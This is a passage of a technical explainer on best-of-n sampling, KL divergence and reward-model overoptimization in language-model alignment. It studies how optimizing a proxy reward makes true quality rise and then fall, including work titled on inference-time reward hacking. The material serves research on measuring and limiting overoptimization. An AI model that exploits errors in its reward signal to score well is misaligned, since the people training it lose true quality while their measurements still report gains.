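The true divergence can also rise in steps. Beirami and colleagues consider five responses. The best has a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the other four are equally likely. The divergence first settles near log 4, or 1.39 nats, as best-of-n concentrates on the second-best response. It rises again only when n approaches 10,000 and the best response starts to appear. At n = 1,000 it is about 1.8 nats, less than a third of what the formula gives.

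They observed the same failure in Google's language model Gemma 9B. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value was clearly too high at about 20 draws. They chose these prompts as illustrations, and in one of the two tests the reward was the model's own log probability, which gives the most likely response the highest reward and so makes ε as large as possible. The results therefore show that the error occurs in real models, but not how common it is.

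Their remedy is an estimator that uses the reference probability of the returned response, which the model can compute. If we write ε for this probability and q = 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ for the chance that the response appears at least once in n draws, the estimate is

(1−q) [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + q log(q/ε).

The estimate is close to the old formula when nε is tiny and close to log(1/ε) when nε is large. It never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true divergence, and the conjecture held in tens of thousands of random trials. For best-of-4 in the running example, the estimate averages 0.59 nats, between the true value of 0.52 and the old formula's 0.64.

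Ties have the same effect as repeats. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) notes that the divergence stays small even at moderate n when a scorer gives many responses the top score. Pass/fail rewards are the extreme case. If the reference passes 10 percent of the time, best-of-16 passes 81.5 percent of the time with a divergence of 1.42 nats, compared with 1.84 nats if there were no ties. The divergence never exceeds log 10, however large n is.

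The win rate n/(n+1) is also an upper bound, because a comparison between two identical responses counts as only half a win. It exceeds the true win rate by at most (n−1)δ/2. As n grows, the true win rate approaches 1 − ε/2, which is 75 percent for the coin and 95 percent in the running example.

### Best-of-4 in the running example

The exact expression gives A a probability of 0.6⁴ = 0.130, B a probability of 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴ = 0.527, and C the remaining 0.344. The mean reward is 1.21 and the divergence is 0.522 nats. We can compare this with two other policies at the same divergence, one that tilts the reference by the reward and one that tilts it by the reward's quantile, with ties counted as half:

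| Policy at 0.522 nats | A | B | C | Mean reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 1.21 | 76.0% |
| Tilted by reward (β = 0.755) | 0.191 | 0.359 | 0.450 | 1.26 | 75.4% |
| Tilted by quantile | 0.142 | 0.482 | 0.376 | 1.23 | 76.1% |

The tilted policy in the second row has the highest mean reward possible at this divergence, and best-of-4 achieves about 94 percent of the tilted policy's improvement over the reference. A tilted policy could match best-of-4's mean reward of 1.21 at a divergence of 0.465 nats, which is 0.057 nats lower than best-of-4's. Best-of-4 has a higher win rate than the tilted policy, within a tenth of a percentage point of the maximum.

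Best-of-4 produces A, the worst response, less often than the tilted policy does, but it also produces C, the best one, less often. Mroueh also derives limits on how much best-of-n can change the probability of any event, and for n = 4 the limit is 0.472. Here best-of-4 lowers the probability of A by 0.470, which is almost the largest change possible.

### Ranks and sizes

The tilted policy depends on how large the differences in reward are, while best-of-n depends only on their order. To compare them, we can write the best-of-n factor as an exponential:

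n uⁿ⁻¹ = n exp((n−1) log u).

As Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND*, this makes best-of-n the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective with β = 1/(n−1) and a different reward, log u, the logarithm of the quantile.

The logarithm is much steeper near zero than near one, so moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises it as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. The table fits Sessa and colleagues' conclusion that best-of-n mainly discourages bad responses and does less to encourage outstanding ones. At β = 1/3, the implicit rewards of the best-of-4 policy are −0.51 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.41 for C. The implicit reward rises by 0.70 from A to B but only 0.22 from B to C, although the true reward rises by 1 each time.

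The difference can be much larger. Suppose C's reward were 100 instead of 2. Best-of-4 would have the same output distribution as before, with an average reward of about 35. A tilted policy with the same divergence would give C a probability of about 0.505 and average about 51. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a milder example, with reference probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n stays well below the optimal tradeoff until n reaches about 50. At n = 4 its average reward is 0.24, compared with 0.32 for the tilted policy at the same divergence.

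This counts against best-of-n only if the sizes of the rewards are meaningful. They are if the reward is money or the number of tests passed. The case is less clear for a reward model trained on comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses is the log odds that one is preferred to the other, so its size carries information. But Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a true numerical reward exists when people supply only comparisons. If they are right, win rate is the natural measure to use instead of mean reward, which is artificial.

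### Near-optimal for win rate

A response's chance of beating a fresh draw from the reference is its quantile, so a policy's win rate is its average quantile. The highest win rate at a given divergence therefore comes from the closed form with u as the reward. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, work this out under the same assumption of negligible individual probabilities. The optimal policy multiplies the reference by a factor proportional to exp(cu), where a larger c means a larger divergence. Its win rate and divergence are

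W = 1 − 1/c + 1/(eᶜ − 1),

KL = cW − log((eᶜ − 1)/c).

At the same divergence as best-of-4, the optimal policy has a win rate of 80.4 percent, compared with 80.0 percent for best-of-4. At the divergence of best-of-16, the two win rates differ by about 0.01 percentage points. Gui and colleagues call best-of-n essentially optimal, which is a fair description for win rate. This also holds on average over prompts, because under their assumption best-of-n has the same divergence and win rate on every prompt.

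Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with "rewind-and-repeat", which keeps drawing until a response reaches a fixed reward threshold. Rewind-and-repeat has a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same divergence, but a higher one for the same average number of samples. If a fraction w of the reference's responses reach the threshold, its divergence is log(1/w) and its win rate is 1 − w/2. At the divergence of best-of-4, it wins 73.5 percent of the time, which is less often than best-of-4 does. With an average of four draws per answer, it wins 87.5 percent of the time, at a divergence of 1.39 nats.

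These results assume that the reward used for selection is also the one that decides the winner. Sriraman and Block relax this assumption and measure a reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two responses sampled from the reference model is better. They prove that if this error is small and n is well chosen, best-of-n achieves the best win rate possible for any method that only samples from the reference model and scores the results, and it uses no more samples than necessary. If n is very large, best-of-n can exploit the reward model's remaining errors. Earlier theory found best-of-n suboptimal, but it used expected true reward to evaluate policies and squared error to evaluate reward models, and both measures depend on the reward's scale.

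### When does the gap in mean reward close?

With pass/fail rewards and ties broken at random, there is no gap between best-of-n and the optimal policy on any single prompt, whatever n is. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of every correct response by one factor and every wrong response by another, just as the tilted policy does. Best-of-16 matches the tilted policy with β of about 0.27 on a prompt with a 10 percent pass rate, and about 0.09 on a prompt with a 50 percent pass rate. The best tradeoff between average reward and average divergence requires the same β on every prompt, so using the same n everywhere is suboptimal when pass rates differ.

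Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, without ties, best-of-n equals a tilted policy if and only if the gap between the highest possible reward and a reference response's reward has an exponential distribution. In that case log u is a linear function of the reward, so tilting by one is the same as tilting by the other. An exact match requires a continuous range of responses, but the two policies are still very close when there are finitely many. With d equally likely responses and rewards of this logarithmic form, the divergence between them is about n/(8(n−2)d²), or 0.000016 nats for n = 10 and d = 100.

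Real rewards can be distributed differently. If they are normally distributed under the reference, the tilted policy gains σ√(2 KL), as shown earlier. Best-of-4 gains 1.03 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 for the tilted policy at the same divergence, and best-of-1,000 gains 3.24, compared with 3.44. Using 250 times as many draws shrinks the shortfall only from 9 percent to 6 percent. Under assumptions it describes as strong, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n as a tilted policy whose β is roughly σ/√(2 log n) for large n, where σ measures the spread of the rewards. Halving β would then require raising n to the fourth power, for example from 10 draws to 10,000.

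The two methods also agree for a more general reason when responses are long. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) study a simplified language model that draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution, with a reward that adds up over tokens. They set n = exp(mδ), so the number of samples grows exponentially with length, and compare best-of-n with the tilted policy whose divergence is mδ. They prove that the KL divergence between the two, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

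In the proof, the reward of a long response depends only on how often each token occurs. The chance that the tokens occur with frequencies φ instead of p is roughly exp(−m KL(φ‖p)). With exp(mδ) draws, we therefore expect to see frequencies whose divergence from p is at most δ, but none further away. Best-of-n picks the highest reward among these, so it solves the same problem as the tilted policy, which is to maximize reward with the divergence capped at δ.

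Real tokens depend on the ones before them. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to Markov models, in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens, and reach the same conclusion, so independence was not essential. They also assume that the reward is a sum of terms that each involve only nearby tokens. This assumption is harder to defend because the correctness of a proof can't be scored that way, though a penalty for repeated words might be.

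The theorem has two practical limits. The number of draws it requires grows extremely fast with response length. At a tenth of a nat per token, a 100-token response requires about 22,000 draws, and a 1,000-token response about 10⁴³. The theorem's conclusion is also only about divergence per token, so the total divergence between the two policies could still grow with length, though more slowly than length itself. In an example from Yang and colleagues with two tokens and two draws, best-of-n produces the most rewarding token 33 percent of the time at each position, but at both positions together only 8 percent of the time. If the two tokens were independent, that would be 11 percent. The tilted policy would keep them independent.

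Mroueh gives a bound for finite n when rewards lie between −M and M, but the bound is too loose to show that the best-of-n and tilted policies are close. It contains the factor exp(2M/β)/√n, where β is set so that the tilted policy's divergence from the reference is log n. A divergence that large requires 2M/β to be at least log n, so the factor is at least √n and the bound grows at least that fast.

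Numerical experiments are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues tested random reference distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible responses, best-of-n was always within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy, for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10, the divergence was still below 0.5 nats. The way they generated the rewards may have helped. They used logarithms of random probabilities, and if those probabilities come from normalizing uniform random numbers, the rewards have exactly the exponential shortfall for which the two policies coincide. Best-of-n would be further from the tilted policy if a few responses had much higher rewards than the rest, as in the example with C at 100.

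### Soft best-of-n

If the sizes of rewards matter, a small change to best-of-n takes them into account. Soft best-of-n, the importance resampling described earlier, picks one of the n draws at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). Its output distribution approaches the reference policy as β grows, and the tilted policy as n grows with β fixed.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n, and that no bound can shrink faster than 1/n in general. At β = 1 the numerator is 0.27, so a few draws are enough. At β = 0.1 it is about 5,500, and the bound guarantees little until n reaches the tens of thousands. In the running example at β = 0.755, a sharper version of the bound gives 0.09 nats for 16 draws and 0.015 for 100. Soft best-of-n thus gets more reward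 per nat than best-of-4 but needs more draws.

Stopping at a finite n is safe as far as divergence is concerned. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that soft best-of-n is never further from the reference than the tilted policy it approximates, for any n. They also show how to estimate an upper limit on its divergence from the selection probabilities alone. If these are p₁, …, pₙ for one batch of draws, the limit is the average over batches of

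log n + Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

This average exceeds the tilted policy's divergence by at most log 2, and a computer search suggests that the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) gives an earlier bound that approaches R/β as n grows, where R is the range of the rewards. That bound depends only on n, β and R, so it doesn't reflect whether the reference already favors the high-reward responses. In tests with eight responses, the new estimate stayed close to the exact divergence. It is not much use for ordinary best-of-n, where one response has a selection probability of 1, because the estimate is then log n, which is looser than the formula.

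Another variation makes the number of draws, n, random. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) draws n from a Poisson distribution before taking the best response, and finds the result practically equivalent to the optimal tilted policy. If n is one more than a Poisson number with mean μ, the returned quantile u has density (1 + μu) exp(μ(u−1)). This is close to an exponential in u, the shape that maximizes win rate, which may explain the equivalence.

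### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses for every prompt. To avoid this extra computation, several groups have trained models to generate a single response from the best-of-n distribution, which replaces the tilted policy as the training target.

The obvious approach is to collect best-of-n responses and fine-tune the model on them, which minimizes forward KL to the target. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, found that this gave a poor tradeoff between reward and divergence. Their own method, vBoN, minimizes reverse KL instead. A slightly simplified version of its objective is

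(n−1) E[log F⁻(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref),

which is the usual penalized objective with log quantiles as the reward. PPO can then maximize it, with each quantile estimated by comparing the response with a sample from the reference. Because only ranks enter the objective, there is no reward scale to adjust.

Sessa and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of the two directions of KL. In summarization experiments with n = 8, equal weights brought the model close to the target by both measures, while forward KL alone raised the reward quantiles less. They also avoid imitating best-of-n directly when n is large. Taking the best of n responses from a best-of-n policy is the same as taking the best of n² from the reference, so ten rounds of imitating best-of-2, each starting from the previous result, would ideally reach best-of-1,024. Like the resets of the reference policy described earlier, this replaces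 one distant target with a series of nearer ones. On Google's Gemma models, the method gave a better tradeoff between reward and KL than standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

Gui and colleagues also use the worst of the n responses. Under the best-of-n policy, the log ratio of the best response exceeds that of the worst by an average of (n−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)), or about 18.1 for n = 8. Their method, BoNBoN, trains the model toward this gap with an IPO-like loss and adds an imitation loss on the best response. The target gap follows from n, so there is no β to choose. On a dialogue task with n = 8, BoNBoN reached higher win rates than other training methods while changing response length less.

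Comparisons of these methods disagree. Amini and colleagues trained a small model to write positive movie reviews and pooled the results of four methods at many settings. In each of two comparisons, vBoN produced half of the results that no other result beat on both performance and divergence, while BoNBoN produced only 4 and 7 percent. DPO came second in one comparison and PPO in the other. Gui and colleagues judged side effects by response length, and Amini and colleagues by KL divergence, so BoNBoN may control one better than the other. In the movie-review experiment, actual best-of-n sampling still did better than every model trained to replace it.

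## Does KL divergence measure how hard a reward has been optimized?

KL divergence tracks optimization well within a single method, such as best-of-n sampling or one reinforcement learning algorithm. It is much less reliable for comparing methods, because two policies can have the same KL divergence from the reference policy even though one was optimized much harder for reward.

Researchers want to measure how hard a reward has been optimized because rewards are usually imperfect. The proxy reward is the score that training or selection maximizes, and the true reward is the quality it is meant to represent. Overoptimization means raising the proxy reward so far that the true reward levels off or falls. To find where this happens, we need to plot the true reward against a measure of how much optimization has taken place.

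### An axis that needs no training run

OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses the policy's KL divergence from the reference to measure how hard a reward has been optimized. For example, if a policy samples from the reference but keeps only responses in a chosen set, halving the set's probability under the reference always adds 0.69 nats to the divergence, whatever the scale of the reward.

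Best-of-n is especially convenient because the formula log n − (n−1)/n gives its divergence without any training. One batch of samples is also enough to estimate its true reward for many values of n. Suppose we draw N responses to a prompt and rank them by proxy reward, from worst to best. The response at rank k is the best of a random subset of size n with probability

C(k−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the true rewards with these weights estimates the true reward of best-of-n. With four responses and n = 2, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The same responses serve for every n up to N, so a single batch traces the whole curve.

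The axis usually shows the square root of the divergence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL in models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, as the square-root rule for small tilts predicts. The KL penalty is unlikely to have produced this pattern. Its coefficient was only 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so it typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. On the paper's reward scale, a gap of 0.1 between two responses means people prefer the higher-scoring one 52.5 percent of the time.

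On a plain KL axis, the reward curve would flatten even with a perfect reward, so flattening is weak evidence that something is wrong with the reward. On a √KL axis, the curve for a perfect reward is close to a straight line, so a downward bend is better evidence of a problem.

Models of different sizes trained against the same reward model had roughly parallel lines. Bai and colleagues suggest that training a small model could therefore help predict a larger model's final reward. They also guess that the line might be an upper bound on the reward at a given divergence. As shown earlier, this bound holds for normally distributed rewards but not for pass/fail rewards when success is rare.

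### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the whole curve, including the decline, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called its score the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They held out 10 percent of these comparisons and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and recorded the gold reward as optimization progressed.

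The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d = √KL(π‖π_ref), two formulas fit the average gain:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted coefficients that differ between the two methods, and β is not the penalty strength. Nearly all the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about best-of-1,400, and the gain there is 1.25 standard deviations of gold reward. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at e times that distance, which is 7.4 times the divergence, so it declines more gradually.

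The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger because Gao and colleagues tested it on data they collected after choosing it. They chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), the new results followed the fitted curve. They also tested whether the reinforcement learning formula extrapolates to larger divergences, but they had already seen those data when they chose that formula. It also can't hold near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. The alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed another parameter.

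Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold reward of −0.34, and among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55.

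The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gains eroded more slowly. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit every proxy size. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This consistency is the best argument for using KL to measure optimization within one method.

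Gao and colleagues also use the law to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh judgments during training. If the policy moves a distance d/k under each of k successive reward models, the predicted gain rises by βd log k. They assume, without testing, that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

### Equal divergence, unequal optimization

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold reward, and also a larger one to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, so its divergence grows only with log n. By contrast, each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy left by the previous step, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

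The tilted policy given by the closed form has the smallest possible divergence for its mean proxy reward, so it never needs more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same mean proxy reward. The extra divergence must therefore come from how training moved the policy, not from maximizing reward itself. These runs had no KL penalty to discourage changes that didn't increase the reward.

Such changes can add a lot of KL divergence. Suppose the reference starts its answers in two equally good ways, each half the time, and training makes the policy always choose one. This adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, and leaves the reward unchanged. Ten independent changes like this add 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000 does. The average divergence can also be small even if the policy has changed a lot on a few prompts. If it moves by 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand and not at all on the others, the average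 is only 0.01 nats. Gao and colleagues make both points in general terms and conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms.

Beirami and colleagues' correction to the best-of-n formula moves the points on a published best-of-n curve to the left or leaves them where they are, so it can only widen the gap between the methods. The shift is largest for short answers.

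The correction doesn't undermine the advance prediction, because the formula only relabels n. Results up to n = 1,000 predicted the gold reward at n = 60,000, whatever the true divergence was. But the correction could change the fitted α and β, and the number of nats at which the gold reward peaks.

Researchers still compare methods at equal KL. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained models with the IPO loss both offline, on a fixed set of responses, and online, on fresh responses from the current policy. On four datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, both versions improved and then got worse as the KL divergence grew. The online version generally did better at the same divergence and had a higher peak on every dataset.

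The difference between the peaks is stronger evidence for online training, because it doesn't depend on the horizontal axis. The comparison at equal KL shows only how much performance each method gets for a given distance from the reference, not that the two methods had optimized equally hard. Performance at a given distance matters if moving away from the reference is itself harmful, for instance because the model may lose other abilities.

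### Is a KL penalty better than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues also varied the penalty strength, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on the divergence the policy had reached, not on the penalty. A stronger penalty made the divergence level off sooner, so its effect on the gold reward was like stopping an unpenalized run early.

In this experiment, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, as we would expect from the closed form. But it didn't measurably increase the gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was larger than without a penalty.

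This result comes from one setup, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also discourages large moves away from a recent copy of the policy, which slows the drift even when the explicit penalty is zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, though training may need more steps to reach that divergence. Gao and colleagues' measurements contradict this for their setup.

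A recent experiment is compatible with the view that the KL penalty acts like early stopping. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps with a penalty strength of 0.005. The gold reward reached a plateau instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the penalty. In single runs at other strengths, the gold reward fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations at 0.001, but by at most 0.007 at 0.01 and 0.05. The weaker penalty may simply have let the policy move further along the same curve of gold reward against divergence. We would need to compare gold rewards at equal divergence to find out whether the penalty also improved the curve.

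### The same hump without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model, but they also overoptimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each method. In place of the gold reward, they used a win rate: GPT-4's estimate of how often people would prefer the model's summary to the human-written one in the dataset.

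The win rate usually rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The runs that moved furthest from the reference often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to overoptimization and stayed closer to the reference at the same β, as expected from its bounded target for each pair.

The reinforcement learning law also fit these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n law, fit about as well. The experiment supports using √KL as the axis but can't distinguish between the two laws.

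Model size mattered more here than in the earlier experiment. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences and started to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. This can be consistent with the finding that policy size hardly matters. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, through its implicit reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

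### How much optimization can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data helped after that, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows like

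√min{log M, K}.

Their theory assumes that responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and that each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. Under these assumptions, no policy can gain more than σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}). The K term gives the familiar square-root rule. The log term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which are possible answers to the prompt, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log m). They also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of this limit, even with noisy labels.

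In their experiments, the gold reward came from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain across the values of n they tried, and they fitted these peaks with a + b√log M.

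With noiseless labels, the fit explained 99 percent of the variance for the two smaller proxies and 97 percent for the largest. With noisy labels, about a third of which were changed, it explained about 95 to 96 percent for the two smaller proxies. Replacing best-of-n with a tilted policy, approximated by reweighting the same responses, made almost no difference.

These fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are weaker evidence for √log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fit as well within statistical error, and slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger proxies, √log M fit better when labels were noiseless. The two are hard to tell apart because, over this range of M, √log M rises by only 40 percent and is nearly linear in log M.

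In practice, the KL budget should depend on the amount of data. If the limit grows like log M, doubling the number of comparisons justifies at most about 0.69 more nats. The theory gives only a rough value for the budget. The upper limit on the gain uses log(1 + 2pM), while the policies constructed in the theory use log(p√(2M)). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, these are 13.3 and 6.7 nats. The experiment explored little of the range between them, because 8,192 draws reach only about 8 nats by the usual formula.

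The theory also doesn't explain why the gold reward falls. Its proxy is the expected true reward given all the data, and optimizing this proxy harder never lowers the true reward on average. The theory therefore predicts a plateau, so the decline must come from trained reward models falling short of this ideal. Taken literally, the theory also predicts no gain on new prompts, because it treats responses as unrelated and the test responses did not appear in the comparisons. The reward models succeeded by generalizing, which p represents only loosely.

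### Choosing another yardstick

Other measures suit comparisons for which KL works badly:

| Yardstick | Useful for comparing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| √KL | Stages of one method, or reward gained per unit of movement | Counts movement that has no effect on reward |
| Proxy reward | Different methods that optimize the same reward model | Depends on that model's scale |
| Win rate under the proxy | Reward models with different scales | Gets close to 100 percent too soon |
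| n | Reward models applied to the same policy by best-of-n | Has no equivalent for a trained policy |

The proxy reward is the most natural alternative, since both best-of-n and reinforcement learning try to raise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike than when plotted against KL divergence, but they still didn't coincide. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

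The win rate doesn't depend on the reward's scale. But for best-of-n it is already so close to 100 percent at n = 1,000 that it would hardly change at larger n, even if the gold reward rose and fell.

The number of draws, n, is easy to interpret and directly measures how much compute sampling takes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, under certain conditions, the expected true reward of best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows, and that the same is true when the reward is plotted against KL. Choosing between n and KL therefore doesn't affect whether there is a peak. Using the same n also compares reward models fairly, provided they select from the same policy's responses.

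Wang and colleagues used best-of-n in this way, with up to 256 draws, or a KL divergence of at most 4.5 nats. Reward models built from the same family of pretrained models as the policy overrated its responses by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than other reward models did. This difference was already present at n = 1 and barely changed as n grew, so it was a fixed bias in the scores that stronger selection did not exploit further.

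Some training methods have no reference model to measure KL from. *RePO* (2025) introduces one such method and fits the same kind of law with the average implicit reward margin between preferred and rejected responses in place of KL. This avoids running a reference model, but the margin is computed on pairs in the training data, not on the responses the policy currently generates.

We can also detect overoptimization by measuring its effect directly. The capture index of Wang and colleagues is 1 minus the ratio of the gold gain to the proxy gain, with both rewards in standard deviations. It is 0 when the whole proxy gain is real, 1 when none of it is, and above 1 when true quality has fallen. In one of their runs, it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, and across the four combinations of policy and proxy it ended between 0.41 and 0.66. Unlike KL, the index requires a gold reward,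 which developers rarely have in ordinary training.

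## Does the KL penalty protect against errors in the reward?

The KL penalty protects well against small errors in a bounded reward, but poorly against large errors on responses that the reference policy almost never produces. Strong optimization tends to find those large errors.

### Small errors cost little on the objective

Suppose we optimize an estimated reward r̂ while the true reward is r. Let π̂ be the tilted policy for r̂, and let e = r̂ − r be the error. By the identity derived earlier, π̂ falls short of the best value of the true objective by β KL(π̂‖π*). This divergence is easy to estimate, because π̂ is just π* multiplied by exp(e/β) and renormalized. For a small tilt, the divergence is half the variance of the exponent, so

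J(π*) − J(π̂) ≈ Var(e) / (2β),

where the variance is over responses from π*. Halving every error therefore divides the loss by four. An error that is the same for all responses to a prompt costs nothing.

In the running example at β = 1, suppose the reward model scores A, the worst response, too high:

| Score given to A (true reward 0) | Loss on the objective | Loss of mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
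| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.062 |
| 0.4 | 0.018 | 0.128 |

Doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss on the objective but only doubles the loss of true reward, which is much larger in both rows. The two losses differ because overrating A moves the policy back toward the reference. This lowers both the true reward and the KL penalty, and near the optimum these two changes almost cancel in the objective.

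### Faster learning, by one measure

Several recent results on bandit problems depend on this second-order loss. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees a noisy reward. After n tries, its estimate of an option's average reward is typically off by about 1/√n. Without a KL penalty, the loss is proportional to this error, so getting within ε of the optimum takes about 1/ε² tries. The penalty makes the loss proportional to the squared error, which reduces the number of tries to about 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, that is 100 tries instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

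Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that this rate holds when ε is small enough, and that no method can beat it. But the constants matter, because the number of samples needed grows like 1/(βε) and cannot fall below a level proportional to D²/β², where D is larger when the reference policy covers the possible responses poorly.

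Other results bound regret, the total shortfall over T rounds of learning. Squared errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to about log T, and *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a logarithmic bound for a broad class of reward functions. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with K options and ignoring some logarithmic factors, regret grows like K log² T/β when β is above √(K/T). When β is smaller, regret grows like √(KT), as it does with no penalty. For 4 options and a million rounds, the boundary is at β = 0.002.

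All these results measure regret on the penalized objective, and the fast rate doesn't carry over to true reward. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy that falls short by ε on the objective can have a mean true reward up to R√(ε/(2β)) below that of π*, where R is the range of the reward. If ε shrinks like 1/n, this bound shrinks only like 1/√n, the ordinary rate. The optimal policy π* can also have a low true reward itself. Ji and colleagues note that a strong penalty keeps the learner near the reference, so low regularized regret need not mean low ordinary regret. In the running example at β = 1, π* earns only 1.06 out of a possible 2.

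The bandit results also assume that the learner keeps observing true rewards with random noise, so its errors average out. If a reward model consistently scores long answers too high, collecting more scores from it will not remove that error.

### Protection against an adversary

A different argument covers errors that don't shrink. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe the penalty as preparation for an opponent who changes the reward after seeing the policy. The opponent may subtract an amount Δ(y) from the reward of each response, provided that

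Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

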